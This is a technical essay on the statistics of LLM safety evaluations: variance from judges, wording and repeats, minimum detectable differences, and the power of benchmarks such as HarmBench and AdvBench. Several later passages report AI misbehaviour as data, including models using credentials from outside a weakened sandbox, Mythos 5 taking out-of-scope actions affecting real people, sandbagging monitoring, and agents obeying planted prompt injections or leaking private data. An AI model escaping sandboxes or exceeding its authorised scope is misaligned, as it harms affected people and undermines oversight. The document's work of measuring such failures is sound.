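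Rough estimates are good enough for choosing a design. With a fixed number of judge calls, the best number of judges is proportional to the square root of Vsj. If a pilot overestimates Vsj fourfold, the evaluator will use twice the best number of judges and half the best number of cases. The part of the error variance that depends on this split will then be 25% higher than necessary. The minimum detectable effect is more sensitive to errors in the estimates, because it is directly proportional to the estimated standard error.

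Scoring noise is cheap to measure. If the company has its judge score 100 replies twice and four verdicts change, the 95% interval for the share of verdicts that change is 1.1% to 9.9%. With a failure rate of 10%, a second verdict is worthwhile once a case costs a certain multiple of the price of a verdict, and that multiple could be anywhere from 1.6 to 31. Scoring all 400 replies again would cost $4 at one cent per verdict. If 16 verdicts changed, the range for the multiple would narrow to between 4 and 14.

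Measuring how much judges favour particular systems costs much more. The *Hidden Measurement Error* pilot can't do it because its model has no term for this favouritism. The company's pilot, with four systems, four judges and 400 requests, would need 1,600 replies and 6,400 verdicts. At two cents per reply and one cent per verdict, that is $96, four times the $24 cost of testing A and B with one judge. If each reply were instead an agent run costing $10, the runs alone would cost $16,000.

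For a single comparison, the company would do better to skip that pilot and use several judges in the main evaluation. If all the judges score the same replies, or at least a shared random subset of them, the results also provide a first estimate of favouritism. Each later comparison of two new versions adds three independent comparisons to that estimate, as long as the four judge models and their instructions stay the same.

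Answers from a pilot can count towards the final result if the cases came from the same random sample and the systems and judges haven't changed. Reusing these answers matters most for expensive agent runs. The evaluator should set the final number of cases from the variance components alone, because adding cases until the gap between A and B becomes significant would raise the false-positive rate above 5%.

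## Where the error lay in evaluations that measured it

Researchers have measured the sources of error in several real evaluations, and their advice conflicts. An analysis of safety verdicts recommended using several judges. A study of language models on questions with known answers recommended collecting more answers per question, and a study of an English speaking test recommended adding tasks instead of ratings. The studies estimated different things and used different scoring rules, systems and prices.

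### Safety verdicts from three judges

The safety data come from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Four systems answered 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, with three prompts for each of 12 kinds of hazard. This gave 141 usable answers. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) marked each answer as safe or unsafe eight times for every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 verdicts cost about $12.

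In the paper's April 2026 version, judges' disagreement about particular answers accounts for 43.9% of the variance of a single verdict. A later version instead breaks down the variance of the benchmark's average. Differences in how lenient the judges are in general account for 43.8% of that variance, and disagreement about particular answers accounts for 16.7%.

The 43.9% and the 43.8% describe different sources of error. Averaging over 141 answers divides the variance from disagreement about particular answers by 141, but it leaves the variance from a judge's general leniency unchanged. If both versions describe the same verdicts, leniency makes up only about 0.8% of the variance of a single verdict. It still becomes the largest source of error in the average.

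Adding cases therefore reduces error less than the usual standard error implies. With one judge and one wording, that standard error was on average 43% too small, and 95% intervals contained the full panel's average only 80% of the time. At 0.57 times the correct size, it accounted for only about a third of the error variance (0.57² ≈ 0.32), and more cases would reduce only that third. Nine times as many cases would lower the correct standard error by roughly 16%.

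Using three judges and three wordings on the same 141 answers also multiplies the number of verdicts by nine, but it lowers the standard error by 49%. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats costs 120 times as much as the original design and lowers the standard error by only another 3%. The best design at the original cost uses fewer cases and more judges, and lowers the standard error by only 9%.

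These costs cover only the judge calls. If each case also required an agent run costing as much as 50 judge calls, making nine calls per run instead of one would raise the total cost by only 16%.

The paper also recommends doubling the number of cases as the best single improvement, which would cut variance by 38.7%. Adding cases helps most, even though judges cause so much of the error, because the calculation starts with three judges and treats them as the only judges of interest, so their average leniency doesn't count as error. Dropping to one judge would raise the variance by 106%. An evaluator with only one judge should therefore add judges before adding cases.

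All of these figures are calculated as if the 141 answers were independent, although four systems answered each prompt. If a prompt that gets a borderline answer from one system tends to get borderline answers from the others, the true standard error is larger.

### What cancels when systems share a judge

The 43.8% figure matters mainly for absolute grades, such as a claim that 94% of a system's answers are safe. When the same judge scores two systems, much of its leniency cancels out in the difference between their scores.

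Some of the error remains, because a judge's strictness rarely changes two failure rates by the same number of points. If one judge flags twice as many answers as another, failure rates of 2% and 4% become 4% and 8%, and the gap between them doubles from 2 points to 4.

The 16.7% from disagreement about particular answers also partly cancels, because it includes any strictness that applies to every system's answer to a given prompt. The analysis can't show how large that part is, because it treats every answer as a separate item.

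The paper acknowledges that its model has no term for a judge's bias for or against particular systems. If a judge marks down many of one system's answers, the model treats the low marks as unrelated disagreements that average out. The AILuminate figures therefore can't show how many judges an evaluator needs to rank systems.

AILuminate's published grades, which run from Poor to Excellent, fall between an absolute score and a comparison. They depend on how a system's violation rate compares with a reference model's. If the same evaluators graded both, some of their leniency cancels out. A fixed group of safety evaluator models produces the grades, so the error from the three judges in this analysis doesn't apply to them directly.

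Two seemingly conflicting findings about pairwise judging can also both be true, because they concern different errors. Anand found that asking judges which of two answers was better nearly removed the ceiling that their favouritism towards whole systems puts on reliability. Adding items does not average out that favouritism. *Hidden Measurement Error* tested pairwise judging on 150 items about political ideology and found that relying on a single judge doubled the variance, compared with a 23% increase for ratings from 1 to 5. The doubling came from judges disagreeing about particular items, an error that does average out over more items.

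The doubling leaves out each judge's average preference for one answer position, because the paper treats its three judges as fixed. Depending on the wording and temperature, Claude Haiku chose answer A in 5% to 15% of comparisons, GPT-4o in 22% to 34% and Gemini in 55% to 71%. Anand compared every system with the same baseline in both orders, which cancels that average preference.

### Questions with an answer key

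MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so it needs no judge. *Hidden Measurement Error* gave 200 of its questions to three models, again with five wordings, three temperatures and eight repeats. Differences in difficulty between questions on the same subject accounted for 43.4% of the variance of a single answer, and differences between subjects for another 6.2%. A further 20.6% arose because some questions suited one model better than another, and 19.8% came from variation between repeated answers.

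Under the paper's budget rule, money therefore goes to new questions first and, once all 200 are in use, to new wordings. This roughly halved the error compared with using a single wording. Asking each question three times in the same wording used two-thirds of the calls for almost no benefit.

Wording mattered even though it accounted for only about 2% of the variance of a single answer, because its effect, like a judge's leniency, persists however many questions the evaluator adds. The usual standard error was 57% too small on average, which implies that about 80% of the error variance in a one-wording score came from the wording. However, two of the three models barely reacted to the wording, so the usual intervals still contained the right value 93% of the time.

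Wang compared pairs of models and found that variation between repeated answers usually exceeds variation between questions. The MMLU result seems to contradict this, but its components describe one model at a time. For one model, the question components add up to about 3.5 times the variance from repeated answers. When two models answer the same questions, the difficulty they share cancels, and the remaining question component, 20.6%, is about equal to the 19.8% from repeated answers.

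Repeated answers become even more worthwhile when the models being compared are closely related. The three MMLU models came from different companies, but Wang's two training runs on SWE-bench Verified started from the same model, so nearly all the questions that were hard for one were hard for the other. Averaging 36 answers per question would cut the standard error of the gap between them to about a quarter of what it is with one answer per question.

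Wang also gives a rule of thumb that, for pass/fail tests, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is about the same as that of one model's score. To derive it, Wang assumes that most questions are either easy or hard for every system, with the chance of a correct answer following a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the average accuracy.

The variance of one answer is p(1 − p). Under this distribution, half of it comes from differences between questions and half from chance in the answer. Pairing cancels the half that comes from the questions. The chance variation in the two systems' answers is independent, so the two remaining halves add, and the variance of the difference is p(1 − p).

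For assistant A's 10% failure rate on 400 requests, the rule gives a standard error of 1.5 points for the gap between A and B, compared with 1.3 from the direct calculation. Wang found that the rule fits many tests, but not those with guessable answers, such as MMLU, when a model scores near chance.

Temperature can change whether repeated answers are worth collecting on the same benchmark. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, variation between repeated answers was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and variation between questions was larger at 0.2, though the total was about the same. A pilot run at 0.2 would therefore lead an evaluator to conclude that repeated answers were hardly worth collecting, and a pilot at 0.8 would lead to the opposite conclusion. The pilot should use the same temperature as the main evaluation.

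Wang's ratios may not hold for safety prompts. An assistant that nearly always refuses harmful requests may vary much less from one attempt to the next, so evaluators should check the ratios before relying on them.

### Leaderboards with close scores

Chatbot Arena's published intervals account only for chance variation in users' votes. The later version of *Hidden Measurement Error* reports that as matches were added, the share of such 95% intervals containing the true value fell to 78%. This happens when the matches share an error that more votes don't reduce.

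Small errors matter more when the scores are close. The paper cites Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that removing fewer than ten of about 60,000 votes changed which model came first. It also cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who documented that Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on the site before launch and published only the highest score. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations of error above their true level.

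On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the intervals for neighbouring models overlapped once they allowed for more sources of error, and the apparent gaps between those models disappeared.

But overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are indistinguishable. Two independent scores with equal standard errors differ significantly once they are 2.8 standard errors apart, while their 95% intervals overlap until they are 3.9 apart. Agents on a benchmark also attempt the same tasks, so a paired comparison might distinguish some agents with neighbouring scores.

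### Unclear scoring rules

Scoring against a safety rubric can require a lot of judgment, whereas scoring against an answer key requires none. In the AILuminate data, the unexplained variation in verdicts ranged across hazards from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. If all of this were scoring noise, a judge scoring the same answer twice would give different verdicts for 0.2% of answers about specialised advice and 6.6% of those about sex crimes. An evaluator could therefore save money by buying extra verdicts only for the hazards on which judges are inconsistent.

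Better judges may not disagree less. *Hidden Measurement Error* had three panels of three judges grade the same 24 AILuminate answers. Disagreement about particular answers made up 23.8% of the variance for the original panel, 28.3% for a panel of open-weight models and 60.6% for a panel of frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The paper concludes that the judges disagree about what counts as safe and that weak models are not the cause.

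That conclusion rests on very few borderline answers, since about 94% of the verdicts in the full dataset were "safe". The original panel's figure was also much lower on these 24 answers than on all 141 (43.9%). Still, the experiment shows that an evaluator shouldn't assume a more expensive panel will agree more.

Disagreement can at least help find the verdicts that people should check. In another test, nine people judged which of two countries each of 50 chatbot responses favoured, and three LLM judges did the same under 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature. The LLM judges matched the human majority every time on the third of responses where their verdicts varied least across combinations, and 54.6% of the time on the third where they varied most.

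Part of this pattern is automatic, because judges that split evenly between two verdicts must be wrong about half the time. The more useful result is that the judges were never consistently wrong on the stable responses. This isn't guaranteed, since the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously on the jailbreak verdicts and were still wrong.

Averaging across judges and temperatures gave 80.2% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for a typical single combination, and did better than 73% of the single combinations. The task was also hard for people, whose agreement was only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the judges' errors probably reflect an unclear question.

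### Tasks, ratings and prices

Human raters can agree well enough that a second rating adds little. *Dependability of Scores for a New ESL Speaking Test* (Lee, 2005) analysed a prototype of the speaking section of TOEFL, an English test from ETS. 261 people each completed 11 speaking tasks, and two raters scored every response from 1 to 5.

Differences between examinees made up 51.3% of the variance. Examinees doing better on some tasks than on others contributed 17.3%, and differences in how the first and second ratings ranked examinees contributed only 1.8%. Most of the rest, 27.6%, combined scoring noise with other interactions.

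For a fixed number of ratings, more tasks always gave higher reliability. Reliability was 0.67 with two tasks rated once each and 0.60 with one task rated twice. The difference shrank as the test grew. Reliability was 0.89 with ten tasks rated once each and 0.88 with five tasks rated twice each.

These comparisons leave out the cost of adding a task. The examinee-by-task variance was 0.225 and the remainder was 0.360, so by the earlier rule a second rating is worthwhile once a new task costs more than 1.25 times as much as a rating. Lee's advice to add tasks therefore holds only when writing and administering a task costs little per examinee.

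The study's design may also partly explain the small rater effect. Lee labelled the ratings "first" and "second" instead of tracking individual raters, and the same people gave first ratings to some examinees and second ratings to others. Differences in severity between raters could therefore cancel out or be counted in the remainder. Lee acknowledges that the data can't separate a rater's severity from inconsistency across examinees.

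Leaving raters out of the analysis changed which tasks it favoured adding. When Lee modelled the two ratings separately, the best five-task test had three tasks based on listening, one based on reading and one independent task. Averaging the ratings before the analysis led to a best test with three reading tasks instead. Raters were less consistent about examinees on the reading tasks, and averaging first made that inconsistency look like real differences in ability. The choice of mix changed reliability by only a few hundredths, but the same mistake could matter more with LLM judges that favour particular systems.

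The examinees also differed widely in ability, with scores from 337 to 673 on an earlier version of TOEFL. If their true speaking scores had been only a third as spread out, the reliability of five tasks, each rated once, would have fallen from 0.83 to about 0.35. The narrower spread alone would not have changed the best split between tasks and ratings, because the error formula doesn't include it. Similar ability changes the best split when it also makes the interactions smaller, as it did for Wang's two training runs.

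Parkes (2000), in *The Relationship between the Reliability and Cost of Performance Assessments*, gave the opposite advice about raters. Fifty students wrote four essays each, and three raters scored every essay, which gave a reliability of 0.75. Parkes used prices from an American writing test, which were $1,725 per prompt, $1.43 per essay rating, and $1 per student for materials. The cheapest design that reached 0.80 used three prompts and nine raters and cost $7,156, compared with $7,808 for the original design.

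Prompts were expensive there because the cost of writing them was spread over only 50 students. When Parkes minimised the number of ratings instead, the best design had eight prompts, two in each of four kinds of writing, with two raters. The table compares the two designs at the same prices. It also shows their costs for 30,000 students and their reliability when students are judged against a fixed pass mark.

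| Design | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for a fixed pass mark | Cost for 50 students | Cost for 30,000 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 prompts, 9 raters | 0.80 | 0.74 | $7,156 | $1.19 million |
| 8 prompts, 2 raters | 0.80 | 0.58 | $14,994 | $0.73 million |

Adding raters is the better use of the budget with 50 students, but adding prompts is better with 30,000. The same reasoning applies to a set of safety prompts, which costs much more per system if the evaluator tests two systems than if the evaluator tests hundreds.

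The eight-prompt design is a poor choice for a pass mark, whatever it costs. The raters differed in general severity almost as much as the students differed in writing ability, with variances of 5.7 and 5.8. When scores are compared with a fixed mark, all of the variation in severity counts as error, and averaging over two raters removes much less of it than averaging over nine.

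## What published safety evaluations can detect

The studies in the previous section collected thousands of extra verdicts to measure their sources of error. But most readers of a safety evaluation have only a failure rate and perhaps the number of test cases. That is often enough to estimate the smallest difference the evaluation could have detected.

### Recovering the detectable difference

Suppose two systems each answer n independent cases once, and the judge flags about the same share q of each system's answers. As before, let D be the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. The smallest true difference that the evaluation would detect 80% of the time is about

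δ = 2.80 × √(2·q(1 − q)/n) / D

The square root is the standard error of the measured gap. Dividing by D converts a gap in flags into a gap in true failures. For 400 cases with 10% flagged, the formula gives 5.9 points with a perfect judge and 7.0 points with a judge that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If the two systems' flag rates are far apart, the evaluator should replace 2·q(1 − q) with the sum of the two systems' variances. For graded scores between 0 and 1, q(1 − q) is the largest variance at an average score of q, so the formula gives an upper limit.

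The detectable difference is usually smaller when both systems answer the same cases, and how much smaller depends on how often they fail together. Readers can set a lower limit without knowing this overlap. With one pass/fail answer per case, a difference can reach significance only if one system passes at least six cases that the other fails. For an 80% chance of six such cases, the expected number must be about 7.9. An analysis of n cases therefore can't reliably detect a difference smaller than 790/n percentage points, which is 2.0 points for 400 cases. The 3.7 points calculated earlier for assistants A and B is between this limit and the unpaired figure.

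| Missing figure | What a reader can still work out |
|---|---|
| Number of cases | At most a minimum number, from the rounding of the percentages |
| Failure rate | An upper limit of 198/√n points, reached at a 50% rate |
| Overlap between the systems' failures | A range from 790/n points to the unpaired figure |
| Similarity of repeated answers to a case | A range, from counting only cases to counting every answer |
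| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | The detectable difference in flags, but not in true failures |
| Judge's favouritism towards particular systems | A lower limit, which may be far too small |

When an evaluation repeats test cases, the size of the change it can detect depends on how similar the repeated answers are, which is sometimes unclear. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an audit with 2,300 sessions over about 1,150 scenarios. Suppose an earlier model misbehaved in 1% of sessions in an audit of the same size. The smallest detectable rise would be about 1.0 percentage point if every session were independent, and about 1.5 percentage points if the two sessions for each scenario always agreed.

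The harmful response rate also depends on whether an evaluation counts prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. But users see individual responses, and Anthropic had sampled five for each prompt. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt as harmful, the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

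In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures from frontier developers, the same paper found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the nine disclosures gave the correlation between related answers.

An overall agreement rate can't replace a judge's sensitivity and specificity. In a pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a judge agreed with 72% of the author's safety labels but matched none of the 11 that marked a risk. A judge that called every answer safe would have agreed with 80%.

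*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems for robots respond to physical risks, is more informative because it reports how many responses humans labeled as passes and failures. On its longer tasks, two experts judged 51 responses to be failures and 49 to be passes. The best judges had a false-positive rate of 5.9%, which corresponds to passing three of the 51 failures. Their sensitivity to failures was therefore 94%, with a 95% interval from about 84% to 99%. Readers can use either end of that range in the formula.

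Very small samples of labels can make it impossible to compare models reliably. In *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents should ask before acting, a strict rule for matching tool calls produced a rank correlation of −0.76 between two measures of the models. When the researchers corrected each model's rate using reviewers' judgements of whether the calls were equivalent, the correlation shrank to −0.21 with one reviewer's labels and −0.39 with the other's. Each model had only 14 to 18 labelled calls, so an error rate estimated from them could have a standard error of up to 13 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the corrected rates were too imprecise to rank the models.

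### Detecting a halving of a 1% failure rate

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculated the power of eight widely used suites to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The published figures match a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. The last column gives the approximate power for a two-sided test, the kind used for the other detectable differences here.

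| Suite | Cases | Published power | Two-sided power |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 13% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 15% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 47% |

Of the eight evaluations, XSTest had the lowest power and SafetyBench the highest. Reaching 80% power takes 3,679 cases per system in a one-sided test and 4,670 in a two-sided test. These numbers assume a perfect scorer, and false alarms can make them several times larger.

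HarmBench's 400 cases are usually too few to confirm that a patch has completely fixed a problem with a 1% failure rate. At that rate, the evaluator would see four failures on average before the patch. For a significant two-sided result, the evaluator would need at least six failures before the patch and none after it. A complete fix would produce that result about 21% of the time, or 42% with AdvBench's 520 cases.

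The calculation assumes the two systems are tested on separate samples of cases. Testing both on the same cases could reduce the number needed. In the best case, where the patched system fails only on cases the old one also failed, about 1,580 are enough. HarmBench and AdvBench are still too small, but SafetyBench might be large enough.

The suites are better at detecting changes in more common failures. At a harm rate of 8%, four of the eight have adequate power to detect a halving of that rate.

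The table compares the suites' sizes, not their quality, and its harm rates are assumed. Two of the suites don't measure harmful compliance at all. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to test whether a system refuses too much. SafetyBench tests safety knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and its 2,100 questions are a filtered Chinese subset. The paper includes these two because developers cite all eight suites to support similar claims about deployment.

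### What a run with no failures proves

A suite that is too small to compare two systems may still put a useful upper limit on one system's failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n. If a system has no failures on AdvBench, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.57%. No failures in 2,100 cases would lower that limit to 0.14%.

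AdvBench has 520 cases, so a model with a 1% failure rate will fail about five of them on average. If a model fails none, the evaluator can rule out that rate. But AdvBench has only a 15% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, because the evaluator would have to tell about five failures from about three, and chance alone can easily produce that difference.

A clean run is weak evidence that a system is free of rarer failures. A system that fails once in a thousand cases has a 59% chance of passing every prompt in AdvBench and a 73% chance of passing all 313 in StrongREJECT. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 cases.

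The limit also has to allow for failures the judge missed. If the judge has a sensitivity of 50%, the limit from AdvBench doubles to about 1.2%. False alarms don't weaken the limit, because a clean run contains no flags, but they make clean runs rare. A judge with 95% specificity would flag about 26 of 520 acceptable answers, so in practice a person has to check the flags before anyone can call the run clean.

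*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* also measures how far a result should shift the odds between two possible failure rates. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 prompts without a failure shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3.

The paper argues on this basis that a clean run can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. At the 1% rate, it credits the clean run with 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure in 520 prompts. Both results favour the lower rate, because a system with a 1% failure rate would usually fail about five times. No number of clean runs cancels out a failure found elsewhere, because a single reproduced failure proves that the system can produce the harmful output.

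Red-teamers, who actively search for failures, need to count trials differently. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has carried out one trial. Its value depends on how often the same procedure would succeed against an unsafe system and against a safe one. If, for illustration, those rates were 90% and 10%, one unsuccessful campaign would shift the odds toward the system being safe by a factor of nine. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% equally well would take about 4,400 fixed prompts with no failures. If the campaign succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe systems, an unsuccessful one would provide no evidence of safety. To measure the success rate against unsafe systems, the evaluator needs a system already known to have the dangerous capability.

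A test run with no failures also puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. The paper compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks, because ordinary queries are a poor substitute for them.

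Statements that monitoring found nothing also need to be turned into upper limits on how often the behaviour occurs. In a system card covering Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no instances of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) or overtly malicious actions. To calculate a limit from this, a reader needs the number of completions monitored and the monitor's sensitivity, which is the share of such behaviour it would catch. With a million independent completions and a sensitivity of 50%, the limit would be about six per million, and it would be 100 times higher with only ten thousand completions.

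### Recent results and their detectable differences

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, describes a test in which Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

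If the true rates for Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were 3.1% and 3.3%, telling them apart would take about 120,000 scenarios per model if each model were tested on different scenarios. Testing both on the same scenarios could reduce that number, but not below about 4,000. With 1,000 different scenarios per model, the test could detect only differences of about 2.2 points or more, which is 11 times the reported gap.

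If both models faced the same number of scenarios once each, there must have been at least 359 to produce the rounded percentages. With 359, the models' results would differ by a single scenario, 11 against 12. The improvement over Mythos 5 is clearer, since a few dozen scenarios would be enough to distinguish 3.1% from 39%.

Pogorelec also reports a capability test from the same release, with a published number of test cases. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. Even without pairing the two models' results, a test of that size can detect a difference of 3.2 points, so the 8.3-point gap is much larger than the noise from the choice of vulnerabilities.

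Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports both the number of safety failures and the number of runs. The UK AI Security Institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The failure rate is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%.

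Suppose the institute tested a successor with another 43 runs. The comparison would have at least an 80% chance of detecting the improvement only if the successor's true rate were about 2% or lower. If none of its runs went wrong, the evaluators could say with 95% confidence that its true rate was below 6.7%. If all the runs used the same challenge, however, they repeat one test case, and these limits apply only to that challenge.

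Agent benchmarks often have too few cases to rank similar models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent benchmarks, once per model. It used 300 cases on InjecAgent, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions planted in the material they read. Eight of the 18 models in its main comparison resisted between 87% and 94% of the attacks. At those rates, the unpaired detectable difference is about seven points, as wide as the range of those eight scores. The score also excludes invalid outputs, which some models produced often, so those models' results rest on fewer than 300 cases.

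The audit used 44 tasks from AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Each task has a graded score, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the smallest detectable difference, about 29 points for models that score near 0.6. The models' safety scores ran from 0.24 to 0.89. The test can distinguish models at opposite ends of that range, but probably not GPT-4.1, at 0.60, from GPT-4.1 mini, at 0.51, unless pairing removes most of the error.

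The number of models limits claims about how benchmarks relate to each other. With seven models, the audit found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and R-Judge, a test of recognising unsafe behaviour in agent records. This apparent trade-off disappeared with 18 models, where the correlation was +0.02. In a later analysis of safety scores and task success, the audit's minimum detectable correlation was 0.62. The largest correlation after adjusting for general knowledge was 0.23, so the audit rightly treated the lack of a significant relationship as inconclusive.

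Publishing a minimum detectable effect is good practice, but readers should check which comparison it describes. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) used 117 scenarios to test whether 15 computer-use agents shared private information with the wrong people. It reported a minimum detectable difference of 11.7 points in leakage rates.

That figure comes from an effect size of 0.259 on Cohen's h, a scale for differences between proportions. This equals 2.80/√117, the formula for comparing one agent with a fixed rate. For two agents tested on separate scenarios, the effect size is 2.80 × √(2/117), or 0.366, and the detectable difference is about 16 points.

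All the agents faced the same scenarios, so pairing their results by scenario should reduce the detectable difference, and the published results allow a rough estimate of how much. Goel and Gurevych define a scenario's difficulty as the share of agents that leaked on it. If the agents had leaked independently of one another, the standard deviation of difficulty would have been about 0.10, given their leakage rates. It was 0.15, which implies an average correlation between agents of only about 0.09, so pairing lowers the typical detectable difference only from 16 points to about 15.

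The 117 scenarios also fall into families, because the researchers generated them from 28 starting ideas. If the differences between agents were correlated at 0.1 within a family, the smallest detectable difference would rise by about 15%, to roughly 18 points.

None of this undermines the paper's main finding, since leakage ranged from 14% for the best agent to 98% for the worst. But five agents leaked in 58% to 68% of scenarios, and the test can't rank them. The scorer is a minor concern, because a judge from another model family changed only 0.2% of the leakage verdicts and two human annotators agreed closely with the original scorer.

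*TASTE*, published in August 2026, is smaller. Baig, Joren and Benton collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and measured how often models preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers did. A model that guesses would score 50% on average, with a standard error of 5.2 points. A model's true accuracy must therefore be about 65%, or 15 points above chance, for the benchmark to have an 80% chance of detecting that it is better than guessing.

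The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, which Baig and colleagues describe as narrowly above chance. For a single model, the 95% limit is 60.2%. But if 19 models had independent preferences unrelated to the researchers', the best of them would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's accuracy also rose with reasoning effort, which is more persuasive evidence. It went from 48% to 60% when the model compared proposals and from 46% to 58% when it scored them one at a time. These two results aren't independent, because they use the same pairs, and a rise of 12 points is only 11 pairs.

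The 92 pairs aren't fully independent, because they came from 50 proposals, some of which appeared in as many as ten pairs. If they carried only as much information as 50 independent pairs, a model would have to beat chance by about 20 points. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers' estimated accuracy of 77% is better supported, at about 2.5 standard errors if the pairs are treated as independent.

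Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) combine 35 benchmarks in MedHELM, a medical evaluation. They analyze minimum detectable effects and note that the significance of differences between models varies by benchmark. Results for each benchmark are more useful than one figure for the whole suite, because the benchmarks use different scoring methods.

For a claim about medical tasks in general, the sample is the 35 benchmarks. If two models are compared on all 35, one would have to be better on about 73% of such benchmarks to have an 80% chance of a significant lead. DeepSeek R1, the top model, won 66% of its comparisons averaged over eight opponents, and the next three models won 63% or 64%. These small differences are weak evidence of which of the four is best.

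A jury of three language models graded open-ended answers in MedHELM. On 56 answers that clinicians had also rated, the jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, and the clinicians' average agreement with each other was 0.43. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury surpassed the clinicians. The 95% interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so its true agreement could be much lower.

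### Claimed improvements and measured floors

Anand tested whether the improvements researchers publish are large enough for their benchmarks to detect. Five fixed search queries returned 628 papers from 2024 to 2026. Anand sampled 320, and a language model successfully coded 312. The rates in the table are for the 227 coded papers that compared systems using an LLM judge.

| Information in the paper | Share of papers |
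|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of test cases | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Control for the order of answers | 15.9% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |

Only 19.8% of the papers stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once. A person who coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers found a rate of 16.7%, close to the model's 20.0%. The 19.8% figure is probably too high, because it includes papers that repeated judge calls only to swap the order of the answers. The share of papers that report uncertainty is less certain, and Anand puts it between 46% and 67%.

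Anand could extract 157 claimed improvements. Of these, 60 used rating scales that could be converted to a common 0–5 scale, and 53 were differences in win rate. Anand left out the other 44 because their scales were unclear or impossible to convert. The median improvement on the 0–5 scale was 0.28 points, and the middle half of these improvements ranged from 0.13 to 0.63.

The fairest comparison uses the 17 improvements measured on MT-Bench, because Anand measured the noise on that benchmark directly. The median improvement was 0.17 points. With one judge and all 80 questions, a difference must reach 0.54 points to be significant, and none of the 17 did. Anand calls this threshold a floor. It uses the 1.96 multiplier, and would be 0.77 points with the 2.80 multiplier.

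This result depends heavily on treating the judge as a random draw. If the judge is fixed instead, the floor drops from 0.54 to about 0.25 points, based on the variance components given earlier. The median gain of 0.17 is still below that floor, so at least nine of the 17 improvements are too, but some of the others might exceed it.

The median claimed improvement in win rate was 7.0 points. Anand's floor for a single judge was about 10 points at the full sizes of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and 37 of the 53 improvements fell below it. For two judges, 27 fell below the floor. The median was also smaller than the 8.6-point advantage systems gained in Anand's test when their answers came first, and few of the papers reported controlling for answer order.

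Anand is cautious about applying a floor measured on one benchmark to results from another. Depending on the floor used, 60% to 73% of the 60 rating-scale improvements fall below it, and Anand treats these shares as upper bounds for three reasons. Most of the improvements came from specialised benchmarks whose noise nobody had measured. Many papers used more than the 30 test cases in Anand's standard comparison. And other benchmarks' own scoring instructions might lower the floor, as MT-Bench's did. The win-rate comparison has a similar weakness, because Anand used a different baseline, different judges and different test cases from the published studies.

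A gain below the floor may still be real, but the evaluation cannot distinguish it from noise. Checking a claim also requires at least the name of the judge and the number of test cases, and only 146 of the 227 papers gave both.

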